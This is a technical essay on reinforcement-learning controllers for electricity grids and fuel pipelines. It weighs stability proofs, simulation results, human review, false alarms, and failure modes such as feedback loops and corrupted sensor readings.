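dV/dt = −D·ω² − ω·u(ω)

The first term is negative whenever ω is not zero. The second cannot be positive if u always has the same sign as ω, which means the inverter never pushes the frequency the wrong way. V then keeps falling until ω reaches zero.

For a whole grid, Cui and colleagues add the energy associated with the angles between generators to V. They prove that V falls at least exponentially if each controller's output is zero when the frequency deviation ω is zero and rises with ω. To enforce this, they build the neural network's output from straight segments whose slopes can change in training but never become negative. Even a badly trained controller therefore meets the condition, an assurance that testing alone cannot provide. The proof doesn't depend on the exact inertia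 of the machines or the layout of the lines, so an error in either would not invalidate it.

But the proof does assume several things about the grid:

- lines lose no energy, and voltages stay at their normal values;
- the angle between any two connected points stays below 90 degrees;
- a steady state exists for the grid to settle into;
- inverters respond at once to an accurate measurement.

The 2025 Iberian blackout first violated the assumption about voltage. The grid then lost synchronism, which takes the angles outside the permitted range, so the guarantee would not have applied to a frequency controller that day. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is only that the frequency will settle. If the batteries reach their limits, the frequency may settle low enough for relays to start disconnecting customers.

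Delay is a subtler problem. An inverter that acts on an old measurement keeps adding power after the frequency has already recovered, and can turn a small disturbance into a growing oscillation. For a simple grid without damping, where inverters supply K gigawatts per hertz, the delay has to stay below

longest safe delay = π·H·S / (f0·K)

H is the inertia constant and S is the machines' combined rating, as in the earlier calculation of falling frequency. For the same 50 Hz grid, with H at 4 seconds and S at 60 GVA, a response of 15 GW per hertz tolerates a delay of about 1 second. Halving the inertia reduces the tolerable delay to half a second, and doubling the response as well reduces it to a quarter of a second. The controller would satisfy the Lyapunov condition in all three cases, because the condition limits the sign of the slope but not its steepness.

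Some differences between the equipment and the model are less dangerous. An empty battery contributes nothing, which the condition permits, so it weakens the response without destabilising it. Cui and colleagues also tested their controllers with more detailed generator models and with the circuits that inverters use to measure frequency. The controllers still worked, which suggests that they can tolerate some departure from the simplified equations, but the proof does not cover these more detailed cases.

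Real lines lose energy, and there is no ready-made formula for V on networks that do. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) trains a second neural network to serve as V and penalises the controller whenever V fails to fall. In simulation this cut costs by about 19 per cent compared with droop, against 14 per cent without the penalty. Controllers trained without the penalty sometimes failed to stabilise the grid, even though their costs were lower than droop's. The method handles a more realistic grid but offers less certainty, because the penalty discourages violations at the states sampled in training but cannot rule them out elsewhere.

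### Grid Mind and voltage control in Jiangsu

The best-known learned voltage controller is Grid Mind, from a research institute in San Jose linked to State Grid, China's largest grid company. In their presentation *Grid Mind* (2019), Shi and Wang cited the fast events of the August 2003 blackout as one reason for the work. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents the system as a new approach to autonomous control, meant to replace settings that engineers mostly work out in advance.

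A controller called "autonomous" may not operate the equipment itself. *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations* calls its agent "closed-loop", which normally means that a controller's output changes the equipment and the resulting measurements return to the controller. But the same abstract says that the agent's strategies support grid operators in taking action. A loop can also close inside a simulator, or through a person who carries out each recommendation, so the label alone doesn't establish who operates the equipment.

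Related work in Jiangsu province came closer to live operation. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company that exchanges live data with the energy management system every five minutes. The prototype is meant to keep voltages within limits and reduce the energy lost in lines without overloading them. The trained agent produces an action in under 20 milliseconds, and numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid supported the method. This evidence does not show that commands went to equipment without an operator's approval.

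The five-minute cycle also matters more than the 20 milliseconds. In Spain, the final rise in voltage led to collapse in less than 90 seconds, so a controller on that cycle could easily have missed all of it. The controller might have helped by keeping voltages lower before the trouble began, but an operator would have had time to review that.

### Emergency load shedding and the HADREC project

The most detailed evidence on learned emergency control comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. Much of its work concerns air conditioners, whose motors stall when a short circuit briefly lowers the voltage. The stalled motors draw so much current that the voltage stays low after the fault has gone. One US planning standard requires voltage to return to 80 per cent of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90 per cent within 0.5 seconds and 95 per cent within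 1.5 seconds. Quickly disconnecting some customers lets the rest of the grid recover.

In their 2019 study, Huang and colleagues trained a controller on the 39-bus model. Every 0.1 seconds it read recent voltages and decided whether to disconnect 20 per cent of the original demand at each of three substations. Low voltage and each megawatt disconnected reduced its reward, and it received a large penalty if any voltage was still below 95 per cent four seconds after the fault.

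The table compares the controller with ordinary relays and with model predictive control, which uses a model of the grid to work out the best sequence of actions. It covers the 462 test cases that needed load shedding.

| Comparison | Cases | Learned controller did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary relays | 462 | 92% |
| Model predictive control with an exact model | 229 | 57% |
| Model predictive control with motor settings 10% wrong | 233 | 91% |

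Model predictive control also took an average of 23.7 seconds to compute, against 0.13 for the learned controller, so it could not have run in time anyway. The last row is the most interesting because real grid models always contain errors. The learned controller needs no grid model when it runs, and Huang and colleagues credit the result to this "model-free" method. But they trained it entirely in a simulator, and the test changed only two properties of the air-conditioner motors. They acknowledge a "reality gap" between such simulations and a real grid.

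PNNL then expanded the work in a project called HADREC, with Google, the utility PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy. *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on a synthetic Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses. The controller reads 726 values and can shed up to 20 per cent of the original demand at each of 258 buses every 0.1 seconds. Training took about 110 hours on 840 processor cores.

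On average, the controller disconnected 26 per cent less demand than conventional relays. In one simulated fault near Dallas, it shed about 1,300 MW and brought voltages back to the required level, while the relays shed over 1,750 MW without restoring them to that level. Relays respond after a fixed delay and measure conditions only at their own substation, so they may act late or in the wrong place.

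According to the paper's abstract, the controller beat relays in 99.7 per cent of test scenarios, but in the detailed results that figure is for the scenarios used in training. Among 37,038 new scenarios that needed load shedding, it did better than the relays in 94.1 per cent, leaving roughly 2,170 in which it did no better. It also disconnected customers in 48 of another 18,962 scenarios that needed no shedding.

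These are still good results, and Huang and colleagues' design keeps the old relays as a backup, with longer delays so that the learned controller can act first. This covers many of the controller's failures, but if the controller fails to act, low voltage lasts longer for customers and equipment than it would with today's relay settings.

The controller is also limited to one kind of emergency because it acts by disconnecting demand. This tends to raise voltage, so it would have been the wrong remedy for the high voltage in Spain. The Texas design includes a filter, based on voltage standards, that blocks unnecessary shedding. In a high-voltage emergency, the controller could probably do no better than stay inactive.

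Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's closing report on HADREC, *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control* (2023), describes further tests on a 20,000-bus model with PacifiCorp's data. It reports improvements over current industrial practice of about 20 per cent in response time and 70 per cent in the amount of generation tripped. The team connected the software to V&R's commercial tools and tested it on data from a real energy management system. The report does not describe any control of a live grid or list any follow-on funding.

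It also describes the product as a way to give system operators fast, effective actions and cut response time from minutes to seconds. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2021) likewise called HADREC a decision support tool, and noted that some supposedly real-time tools run 5 to 15 minutes behind events. Faster advice would help in an emergency like Ohio's in 2003, which took an hour to develop. But in the Texas simulations the controller acted every tenth of a second and gained much of its advantage by shedding demand early. If a person has to approve each action, those results no longer show how well the system will perform.

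### What has closed the loop on real equipment

Batteries on many grids already respond to frequency changes automatically, using rules that engineers wrote. A 2025 report by NERC, the North American reliability regulator, found evidence that batteries can improve the first response to a disturbance, according to Energy-Storage.news' *frequency regulation* page. Recent field tests extend this to new control functions, but their stated purpose was to test storage and control strategies on physical equipment, not machine learning in particular.

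| Work | Where it ran | Learned control? | Closed loop on real equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues' frequency controller | 39-bus simulation | Yes | No |
| HADREC | Simulations of up to 20,000 buses, some with utility data | Yes | No |
| Jiangsu voltage prototype | A working control centre | Yes | Not established |
| Westnetz battery, Germany | A real grid | Not its stated purpose | Yes |
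| Oak Ridge battery, Tennessee | An outdoor test site | Not its stated purpose | Yes, on a small scale |

The German test described in ESS News' *Successful test of grid frequency stabilization with German battery storage* (2026) followed extensive simulation and laboratory work. The grid company Westnetz wanted to learn whether a battery could help hold frequency steady as well as relieve congestion. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used to test control strategies on emulated batteries and have now added a physical one, according to ESS News' *US national lab deploys Viridi battery for grid control research* (2026). The new battery stores 146.7 kWh, about as much electricity as five American homes use in a day. Researchers could use a site like this to test a learned controller against real delays and measurement errors without endangering a city's supply.

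None of the five demonstrates a learned controller directly controlling a working grid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control of Wind Turbines for Fast Frequency Response* (2025), a later PNNL study of wind farms that hold power in reserve, shows that research on the fast layer continues. Cassiadoro and colleagues write that most machine learning proposals never reached control rooms, partly because developers had not tested them enough on large and changing networks and because records of major disturbances are rare. They also say that operators must be able to take manual control if a tool malfunctions. Operators can do this with a dispatch program, but they don't have time to take over from a load-shedding controller that has to finish within a second or two.

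### Acting before anyone can review the decision

This layer is the hardest test of Perrow's theory. A learned emergency controller is the kind of built-in safeguard that a tightly coupled system needs, but if it interacts with the grid unexpectedly, people have no time to work out what is happening. In the ten seconds someone might take to read an alarm, the Texas controller could send 100 rounds of commands. Even several minutes may be too short. Huang and colleagues point out in their 2019 study that the 2011 blackout in the south-western United States developed over 11 minutes, and operators could not understand its causes in time to act effectively.

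Relays and governors have acted without human approval for decades, and grids could not work otherwise, so replacing a relay with a learned controller removes no human check. Conventional devices also make mistakes. A wrongly set device started the 1965 blackout, relays spread the one in 2003, and plants in Spain made high voltage worse by following a fixed rule. A learned controller might even loosen the grid's coupling by stopping a cascade sooner.

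This reply is right about speed, but it barely addresses whether people can understand the device. Investigators could divide a voltage by a current to explain why the Sammis–Star relay acted in 2003. They could have done the same calculation before the blackout if they had thought to check that combination of load and voltage. No comparable calculation explains why a network with 726 inputs shed demand at one bus in Dallas and not at another. A relay also usually acts on one line or substation, whereas a fault in the Texas controller could disconnect customers in four cities at once.

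By that standard, Cui and colleagues' frequency controller is more like a governor than like HADREC. It has one input and one output, so an engineer can draw its whole behaviour as a curve, check that the curve never slopes the wrong way, and compare its steepest part with the delay in the equipment. Whether a controller uses machine learning matters less here than how much of the grid it measures and controls, and whether anyone can examine its behaviour before an emergency.

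## Learned controllers for pumps, compressors and leak detection

Most pipeline decisions allow more time than frequency regulation does. Companies have mostly used that time to let people check what software recommends. Nearly all published examples of learned control are simulations.

### What a pipeline controller decides

On a gas line, a human or software operator must choose which compressors run, how much each raises the pressure, and how the valves route the gas. The pressure must stay below the pipe's limit everywhere and above an agreed minimum wherever customers take gas. A liquid line requires similar choices about pumps and valves. If it carries several fuels, it also needs a schedule for when each batch enters the line and when each station draws from that batch.

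These choices affect the energy bill. Shao, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Detailed Scheduling of Multiproduct Pipelines using Action-Decoupled Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula in which the pressure lost to friction rises with the flow Q to the power 1.75. Pumping power is pressure times flow, so

power needed to overcome friction ∝ Q^2.75

A good schedule keeps the flow steady. A pipeline that alternates between 800 and 1,200 cubic metres an hour delivers as much as one that runs steadily at 1,000, but uses about 10 per cent more energy to overcome friction.

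Conventional optimisation already handles much of this. Zlotnik, Chertkov and Backhaus (2015), in *Optimal Control of Transient Flow in Natural Gas Networks*, choose compressor settings over 24 hours to minimise the energy used, subject to the equations of gas flow and the pressure limits. The network must end the day in the state it started in, so the plan cannot save energy by draining the pipes. If no plan can supply everyone, a second calculation minimises the shortfall for customers without guaranteed delivery. Older planning methods assumed that customers drew gas at a constant rate all day, which became unrealistic once gas-fired power plants began to balance wind and solar power.

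Automation is attractive because operators have so many options to choose from. Where major pipelines meet, a compressor station can be closed, bypassed or active, and an active station can combine its machines in several ways. *Controlling transient gas flow in real-world pipeline intersection areas* (Hennings, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports up to 2,000 feasible operating modes at a single junction in Germany, so a plan covering only three time steps could have 8 billion possible sequences.

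A project for one of Germany's largest gas network operators uses mathematical optimisation, not machine learning. Engineers write out the equations and limits, and a solver looks for a plan that meets demand with as few changes as possible. Fewer changes reduce wear on the equipment and let dispatchers understand and carry out the recommendations.

### A learned supervisor for gas compressors

*Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained on a simulated offshore platform. The platform removes carbon dioxide from natural gas, exports the treated gas and injects the carbon dioxide underground. Its groups of compressors share pipes, so a change in one disturbs the others. Conventional controllers each regulate one pressure or flow and coordinate poorly in these conditions.

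The agent works one level above those controllers. It receives 28 values, including pressures, flows, temperatures and the elapsed time. It can raise or lower five targets by a limited amount: four pressures and the flow that bypasses the carbon dioxide separator. The conventional controllers then try to reach the new targets. The agent cannot override the safety systems, including the one that prevents surge, a violent reversal of flow inside the compressor.

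During training, the agent loses reward for missing pressure and flow targets, recirculating gas unnecessarily, changing the targets abruptly and running compressors too hot. Only the last penalty enforces the temperature limits in training, which range from 390 to 440 kelvin, so the agent can exceed a limit if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

Torraca Neto and colleagues tested the agent by suddenly increasing the incoming gas flow by 20 kilograms a second. They compared it with fixed targets and with model predictive control.

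| Measure | Learned agent against fixed targets | Learned agent against model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Total deviation from targets | About 54% lower | Within about 5% |
| Average power | Slightly higher | About 7% higher |
| Temperature violations | More | 80–90% more, and about 40% larger in total |
| Computing time | Similar | About 55 times shorter |

The agent coordinated the compressors well but saved no energy, and it broke the temperature limits more often than either alternative. The predictive controller compared only 16 possible sequences at a time, so a more thorough version might have done better.

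The test may also have put the agent at a disadvantage. Each training run covered 300 seconds of operation, but the increase in gas came at 400 seconds. Elapsed time is one of the agent's inputs, so the test took it outside the range it had trained on, which might explain some of the overheating. On a real platform, the safety systems would presumably shut down a dangerously hot compressor, so a bad target would be more likely to interrupt the compressor's output than to destroy the machine.

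Liu, Long and colleagues (2024) do report an energy saving. In *A novel optimization framework for natural gas transportation pipeline networks*, they trained an agent to set compressors on three simple simulated networks. Its settings used 4.6 per cent less power than those of a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of trial solutions, and it took 97.5 per cent less time than dynamic programming, which works through the options systematically. These figures use different baselines, and using less power than the genetic algorithm does not show that the agent beat the best conventional plan. The tests also assumed steady flow.

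### Scheduling fuel on a Chinese pipeline

Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to schedule a real 375.5-kilometre pipeline in China, again in simulation. The line carries diesel and two grades of petrol to four delivery stations. The agent receives the position of each batch, the properties of the fuel passing each station, the remaining deliveries and its previous action. It first chooses how long to hold the next flow rates, then chooses the rates into the pipeline and out at each station.

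The software converts the agent's output into flows that are always within the flow limits. Pressure limits are again enforced only through a penalty in training, although the schedule Shao and colleagues present stays within them.

The agent was compared with a commercial solver working on a simplified, linear version of the problem. The solver's deliveries differed from the orders by 6,250 cubic metres, the smallest difference possible because the plan put that much more fuel into the line than customers had ordered. The agent's deliveries differed by 7,153 cubic metres, but its flow changes added up to a third of the solver's, and it took 25 minutes while the solver took nearly 11 hours.

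The agent spent those 25 minutes training on one delivery plan. A new plan requires new training, so the training is in effect a search for a schedule. This makes the agent much easier to use safely than a controller that acts on live readings, because engineers can check the finished schedule with ordinary software and then discard the agent. Speed matters less when pumping that much fuel takes at least eight days, but it would matter more if a refinery broke down and the company needed a new schedule the same afternoon.

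A learned model can also replace a smaller part of the calculation. *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation* (2026) keeps the physical equations in a conventional optimiser and replaces only the minimum-pressure limits with a learned constraint. In one steady-state test, the researchers also removed the equations for pressure loss along the pipes. The compressors' energy use hardly changed, and the number of minimum-pressure violations rose by at most two at each tolerance.

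### What pipeline companies use

TC Energy, which runs one of North America's largest gas networks, has a tool misleadingly named Autonomous Pipeline. According to TC Energy's *Better operational decision making through machine learning* (2021), the idea began as a dashboard and grew into software that predicts outcomes and gives recommendations to the company's gas controllers.

A later TC Energy tool looks for compressor combinations that burn less fuel. *Natural gas pipeline operator drives major emissions reductions with AI-powered compression optimization*, a case study by AVEVA, one of the company's software suppliers, reports that the tool checks every US station every 15 minutes and that supervisors validate its suggestions. TC Energy carried out 180 suggestions between June 2023 and January 2025, which avoided 54,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. That is about nine suggestions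 a month from software that runs nearly 3,000 times a month. The case study does not give how many suggestions supervisors rejected, or separate the effect of machine learning from that of ordinary engineering models.

Enbridge, another large North American pipeline company, similarly describes its Energy Optimizer as a source of information that helps control-room operators decide how to move energy efficiently.

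The closest case to direct control is pipeBOT, software from the Canadian developer CruxOCM that the American energy company Phillips 66 agreed to pilot in 2021. CruxOCM (2021) said the software offered autonomous start-up and shutdown and could reach a target flow up to 40 per cent faster. Phillips 66 later extended its use of the software, and CruxOCM claims that operators enter up to 85 per cent fewer commands.

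CruxOCM's system seems to automate real pipelines, but it isn't clear that its controller is learned. The company's patent application, *System and Method for Autonomous Operation of Pipeline and Midstream Facility Systems* (2024), describes predictive control that sends commands to pumps and valves through the existing SCADA system. Machine learning may adjust the controller's priorities or its model of the pipeline, and operators can return to manual control at once. The application describes what the company wants to protect, which may differ from what it has installed.

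*天然气管网系统节能降耗优化技术研究与实践*, an article on saving energy in gas networks from a journal of China's state pipeline company, PipeChina, uses AI to predict daily gas demand. A conventional optimiser then plans operations from the forecast.

| Software | What it produces | What happens next | Learned control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC Energy's compressor tool | Recommended combinations | Supervisors approve or reject them | No, advice only |
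| Enbridge's Energy Optimizer | Operating information | Operators decide | No, advice only |
| Phillips 66's pipeBOT | Commands | Equipment responds while operators supervise | Not established |
| PipeChina research | Demand forecasts | A conventional optimiser uses them | No, forecast only |
| German junction project | Recommended operating modes | Dispatchers decide | No machine learning |

None of these public accounts shows a learned controller operating a pipeline without human approval. Lu and Cheng (2026) likewise find in their review, *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Pipelines*, that companies generally have experts check AI recommendations before anyone acts on them.

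Operators have a commercial reason to go further. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *How midstream automation can secure America's energy future* claims that closed-loop automation can raise throughput by 7 to 12 per cent by keeping a pipeline continuously at its hydraulic limit. A 10 per cent increase in flow requires about 18 per cent more pressure to overcome friction, by the formula above.

### Leak detection and false alarms

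A leak detector only classifies readings as normal or suspicious, and an operator or another program decides what to do about an alarm. Lu and Cheng cite tests of two neural networks on noisy data from wireless sensors. The better one had an overall accuracy of 96.8 per cent and raised false alarms in 4.2 per cent of normal cases, compared with 6.1 per cent for the other.

These rates sound low, but leaks are rare. Suppose a company divides a pipeline into 100 sections and the better detector judges each section once a day, which makes 36,500 judgements a year. Suppose also that there are two leaks a year and the detector catches both:

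false alarms = 0.042 × 36,498 ≈ 1,533

share of alarms that are real = 2 / (2 + 1,533) ≈ 0.13%

Only about one alarm in 770 would be real. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 99.99 per cent accurate on the same pipeline, so accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness. To limit false alarms to one a month, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.033 per cent, nearly 130 times lower, and even then only one alarm in seven would be real.

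The company could require a second detector to confirm each alarm. If both had the same error rate and their mistakes were unrelated, false alarms would fall to about 64 a year. But starting a pump changes pressure and flow together, so it could easily trigger false alarms in both detectors at once. A leak would also go unreported if either detector missed it.

If every alarm shut the pipeline automatically, the better detector would stop it about four times a day. Under the test applied earlier to Colonial's shutdown, p·L > C, with one real leak in 770 alarms, automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if letting a leak continue would do more than about 770 times as much harm as a stop. With one real leak in seven, it would have to do only about seven times as much harm, which is plausible for a large petrol leak near a town. Unnecessary stops are also risky, because a badly sequenced shutdown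 can cause a pressure surge in a liquid line, and a long one can leave gas customers without heating.

Sending every alarm to an operator avoids those stops but creates alarm fatigue. Investigating 1,533 false alarms a year at 20 minutes each would take more than 500 hours. An operator who has just dismissed several hundred can reasonably expect the next one to be false too, and may check it less carefully. Lu and Cheng also warn of the opposite problem, in which operators trust a detector so much that they respond slowly to a leak it has missed. Both could happen in the same control room, much as FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 doubted their callers but trusted their silent alarms.

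### Time to correct a bad command

How much human review can achieve depends on how quickly a bad command does damage, and here liquid and gas lines differ greatly.

| Bad command | Liquid line | Gas line |
|---|---|---|
| Close a valve too quickly | Pressure jumps at the valve at once and 100 km upstream after about 100 seconds | Pressure builds more slowly because gas compresses |
| Stop a pump or compressor | Pressure changes at the next station within a minute or two | Stored gas may supply customers for hours |
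| Send the wrong fuel | About a day before it reaches the first station on the Chinese line | Rarely arises |

The last row shows that a long delay does not always make a mistake easy to fix. Operators on the Chinese line would have about 25 hours to notice the wrong batch, but they could not move it behind the next one. They would have to arrange for another station to take it or find a tank for it.

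Operators of a gas line can have hours to respond to a problem because its long pipes store gas. But the pipes inside a junction are so short that Hennings and colleagues could ignore the gas stored there, and a bad target can overheat a compressor well before any customer's pressure falls. A 15-minute advisory cycle like TC Energy's therefore suits decisions about moving gas across a network, but each machine still needs automatic protection.

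On a liquid line, a person can usefully review a valve command before the software sends it. Once it is sent, there may be time only for relief valves and pump shut-offs to act. Gas lines allow slower corrections because they hold stored gas, but they are losing some of this advantage. Zlotnik and colleagues point out that gas-fired power plants can change their output quickly, and a plant that starts up at short notice draws down the stored gas.

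## How learned controllers could add unexpected interactions

Extra time helps operators only if they can work out what has gone wrong, which depends on the system's interactive complexity, Perrow's other scale. Even without changes to the wires or pipes, new software can change five of his eight signs of complexity: shared causes of failure (his "common-mode connections"), feedback loops, multiple interacting controls, indirect information and limited understanding.

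A learned controller could add to all five. Few learned controllers run real equipment, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulated grids, often the same small model with 14 substations. Ordinary controllers have many of the same faults, so it makes sense to ask what learning adds.

### Shared causes of failure

A trained model can be a common-mode connection even when its copies run on machines hundreds of kilometres apart. The copies have the same blind spots because they came from the same training, and a vendor may send them all the same faulty update at once.

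Suppose a battery controller mishandles one storm in a hundred. If two controllers make unrelated mistakes, both will fail in about one storm in 10,000. If they are copies and the storm produces similar readings at both sites, they will fail together in about one storm in 100, so the second controller is almost useless as a backup. *Accidents, Normal* cites Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system, for the argument that redundancy may do more harm than good.

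Hardly any learned grid controllers are in service, so there is little field experience of bad updates to them. The closest example is from Spain, where some owners of conventional power plants appeared to have kept the manufacturer's default settings before the 2025 blackout. Like a vendor update, a default setting lets one company's choice determine how equipment behaves in many places.

Devices can also act together without sharing software if they all respond to the same signal. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020) call this unwanted synchronisation in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, a review for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission. One of their examples is the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Fuel shortages at Heathrow airport led to misunderstanding, and drivers with no connection to one another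 rushed to buy petrol at the same time.

A price can synchronise machines in the same way. *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) simulates cars that charge through a single transformer, at a price that falls as solar output rises. Each car arrives in the morning, stays for 7 to 10 hours and charges at 22 kW.

Suppose 100 such cars each need 37 kWh, and the transformer can charge 40 at once. If their charging times are spread out, it can charge them all in about 4.2 hours. But a simple rule that chooses the cheapest times would make nearly every car charge during the same 100 minutes around midday. The cars would then demand 2.2 MW from a transformer that can supply 0.88 MW, even though every car was following its instructions correctly. The simulation handles such overloads by disconnecting the excess cars at random.

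Learning might reduce the crowding. In this simulation, a car earns no reward for a period when congestion stopped it from charging, which encourages it to try a less popular time. With Thompson sampling, one of the methods, each car also draws its estimate of a period's value at random from a plausible range, so cars with identical data may choose different periods. But the range narrows as the cars collect more data, and they could still all move from noon to two o'clock together.

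Each car's learning also changes the conditions the others face. Rate and colleagues point out that real fleets will inevitably use different charging algorithms, and that the mixture can affect how well each one performs. An update from one carmaker could therefore create an unplanned interaction, in Perrow's sense, by disrupting the charging of another maker's cars, even if they are connected only through the transformer.

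### Feedback loops

The price in that simulation depends on the sun, not on how many cars are charging. But grid frequency and voltage change when devices respond to them, which creates a feedback loop.

Suppose N identical controllers measure the same frequency deviation at the same moment, and each corrects a fraction g of it. Together they correct g·N of the deviation, so

next deviation = (1 − g·N) × current deviation

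The table shows what happens to a deviation of 0.2 Hz when g is 0.01.

| Number of controllers | Multiplier at each step | Deviation after one, two and three steps (Hz) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.100, 0.050, 0.025 | Settles smoothly |
| 150 | −0.5 | −0.100, 0.050, −0.025 | Overshoots but settles |
| 250 | −1.5 | −0.300, 0.450, −0.675 | Swings grow |

At the limit of 200 controllers, the deviation changes sign at every step without shrinking. With more controllers, the swings grow. On a real grid they could not grow forever, because batteries would soon reach their maximum power or relays would start disconnecting equipment.

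All the controllers in the table work as designed. An engineer who tested one of them, or fifty together, would find no fault. The problem arises because each controller acts on a measurement that does not yet include the others' corrections. If 250 controllers instead took turns, each measuring after the previous one had acted, each would remove 1 per cent of the remaining deviation. Together they would reduce it to about 8 per cent of its original size (0.99^250).

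Controllers with fixed rules have the same weakness, but engineers know their g and can limit the total response. A learned controller's g may vary with the situation. Suppose 150 controllers have a g of 0.01 in ordinary conditions but 0.015 on cold evenings with little wind. The multiplier then changes from −0.5 to −1.25, and the swings grow on the evenings that tests are least likely to cover.

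Finding g is also harder, because an engineer has to measure the response of a network with hundreds of inputs in many states. Retraining may then change g. If an update raises g from 0.01 to 0.015 everywhere, a single controller may perform better in its own tests while a group of 150 becomes unstable.

Training a controller in isolation can make this worse. In a simulator with no other controllers, if large corrections carry little penalty and there is no delay, the best choice is to correct the whole deviation at once (g = 1). Two copies on the same grid would multiply the deviation by −1 at each step, so it would swing indefinitely, and three would multiply it by −2. The stability condition that Cui and colleagues built into their frequency controllers does not prevent this, because it does not limit their steepness.

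Designers can avoid the problem by training controllers together, and some evidence suggests that this works. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) tests learned controllers at several generators in simulation. After a fault at a location not included in their training, the controllers brought frequency deviations within a narrow band in about 6 seconds. A conventional linear controller averaged nearly 58 seconds for the same fault.

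So learned controllers on the same grid do not necessarily work against one another. But a fault in a new place is a milder test than adding many more controllers. Federated training, in which sites share what their models have learned but not their raw data, can also spread an error learned at one site to the others.

### Multiple interacting controls

A learned controller usually joins a grid or pipeline that already has several layers of control. During training it adapts to how those layers behave, and it may come to depend on them in ways its designers did not intend. If someone later changes one of the older controls, the learned controller may fail even though nobody has changed it.

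Experiments by van der Sar and colleagues on the 14-substation grid show this clearly. They trained agents alongside simple rules written by people, then changed the rules after training. One rule set the line load at which the agent began to act. Another returned substations to their standard layout when the grid was safe and a simulation showed that this would help.

| Rule during training | Rule during the test | Average share of the run survived |
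|---|---|---|
| Act when a line reaches 95% of its limit | The same | 87.3% |
| Act when a line reaches 95% of its limit | Act at 99% | 95.8% |
| Act when a line reaches 95% of its limit | Act at 80% | 19.1% |
| Return to the standard layout when safe | The same | 93.5% |
| Return to the standard layout when safe | No such rule | 58.9% |

When the threshold was lowered from 95 to 80 per cent after training, the grid survived for slightly less of the run than the 20.9 per cent it survived with no control. The change looks cautious, because the agent starts to act while lines still have plenty of spare capacity. An agent trained with the 80 per cent threshold survived 45 per cent of the run, so acting early was difficult for these agents in any case, but the mismatch between training and use made the result much worse.

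Removing the layout rule also harmed the agents that had come to depend on it in training. Agents that had never had the rule survived 87.3 per cent of the run, so it was not essential to controlling this grid. An engineer who knew only that other agents managed without the rule might reasonably have switched it off.

Conventional controls interact badly too. Some long power lines have capacitors in series, which cancel part of the line's inductive reactance so that it can carry more power. The capacitors and the rest of the network have a natural frequency of oscillation:

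natural frequency = f0·√(capacitive reactance / inductive reactance)

If capacitors cancel half of a line's reactance on a 60 Hz grid, the natural frequency is about 42 Hz. A wind farm's electronic controls can amplify oscillations near that frequency if they respond strongly there, even though the wind farm and the line each work well separately.

*Policy Gradient-Based EMT-in-the-Loop Learning to Mitigate Sub-Synchronous Control Interactions* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to prevent such oscillations in a detailed simulation based on the Texas grid. The learning algorithm adjusts the gains that determine how strongly a wind farm's existing controllers respond, and its reward depends on the energy in the oscillation. Here learning is used to remedy an existing interaction. Engineers can also interpret the resulting gains, unlike the weights of a large neural network.

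A learned supervisor may also help controls that share pipes, as on the simulated gas platform described earlier. It can reduce the many small conflicts that arise when controllers interact, but it adds a shared cause of failure because they all depend on it.

### Indirect information

Operators of grids and pipelines already see most of their equipment through sensors. A learned controller acts on sensor readings, which may be wrong, using a calculation that the operator cannot follow. If it switches a power line for no apparent reason, the operator has to decide whether the grid, the reading or the controller is at fault.

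Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measured how a learned agent copes with wrong readings on the 14-substation grid. The agent's job was to relieve overloaded lines. They altered only the data the agent received, not the simulated grid. The results are averages over 35 runs of up to 28 days.

In the first test, readings went missing or became inaccurate at random, for half an hour on average. At the lowest error rate, about one reading was wrong at any given time, and the agent kept the grid running for about 95 per cent as long as it did with correct data. Its total reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90 per cent of normal, except at the highest error rate, when about six readings were wrong at once. But the agent took more actions to earn the same reward. On a real grid, operators would have to follow more switching,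 much of it unnecessary.

One way of deliberately manipulating the readings changed fewer than two of the agent's decisions in every thousand and did little harm. The most damaging manipulation came from a second program that had learned to mislead the agent. It changed about 53 decisions in every thousand, compared with 34 for the heaviest random errors, and reduced survival, total reward and reward per action to below 30 per cent of normal. The harm depended heavily on which decisions went wrong, as well as on how many.

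The agent's mistakes were also hard to predict from the size of the error. When a random error changed its choice of action, the new action had almost nothing in common with the old one, scoring about 0.005 on a scale where identical actions score 1. Some of these changes may have been from acting to doing nothing, or the reverse, in which case the two choices would have no switching in common. In one of the manipulated runs, the grid recovered from a large disturbance in about 20 steps (100 minutes) but needed about 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) to recover from a smaller one.

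Conventional software also has trouble with bad data, but automatic generation control suspends itself, which makes the failure visible. The agent in these tests had no comparable way to stop and kept acting on the false readings.

The test was harsher than the intended use because the simulation carried out every action without review, whereas Tjhay and colleagues intend a person to review the agent's recommendations. A dispatcher with separate, correct readings might have rejected many of the bad actions. But if the dispatcher's screen showed the same false reading, the recommendation would probably look reasonable.

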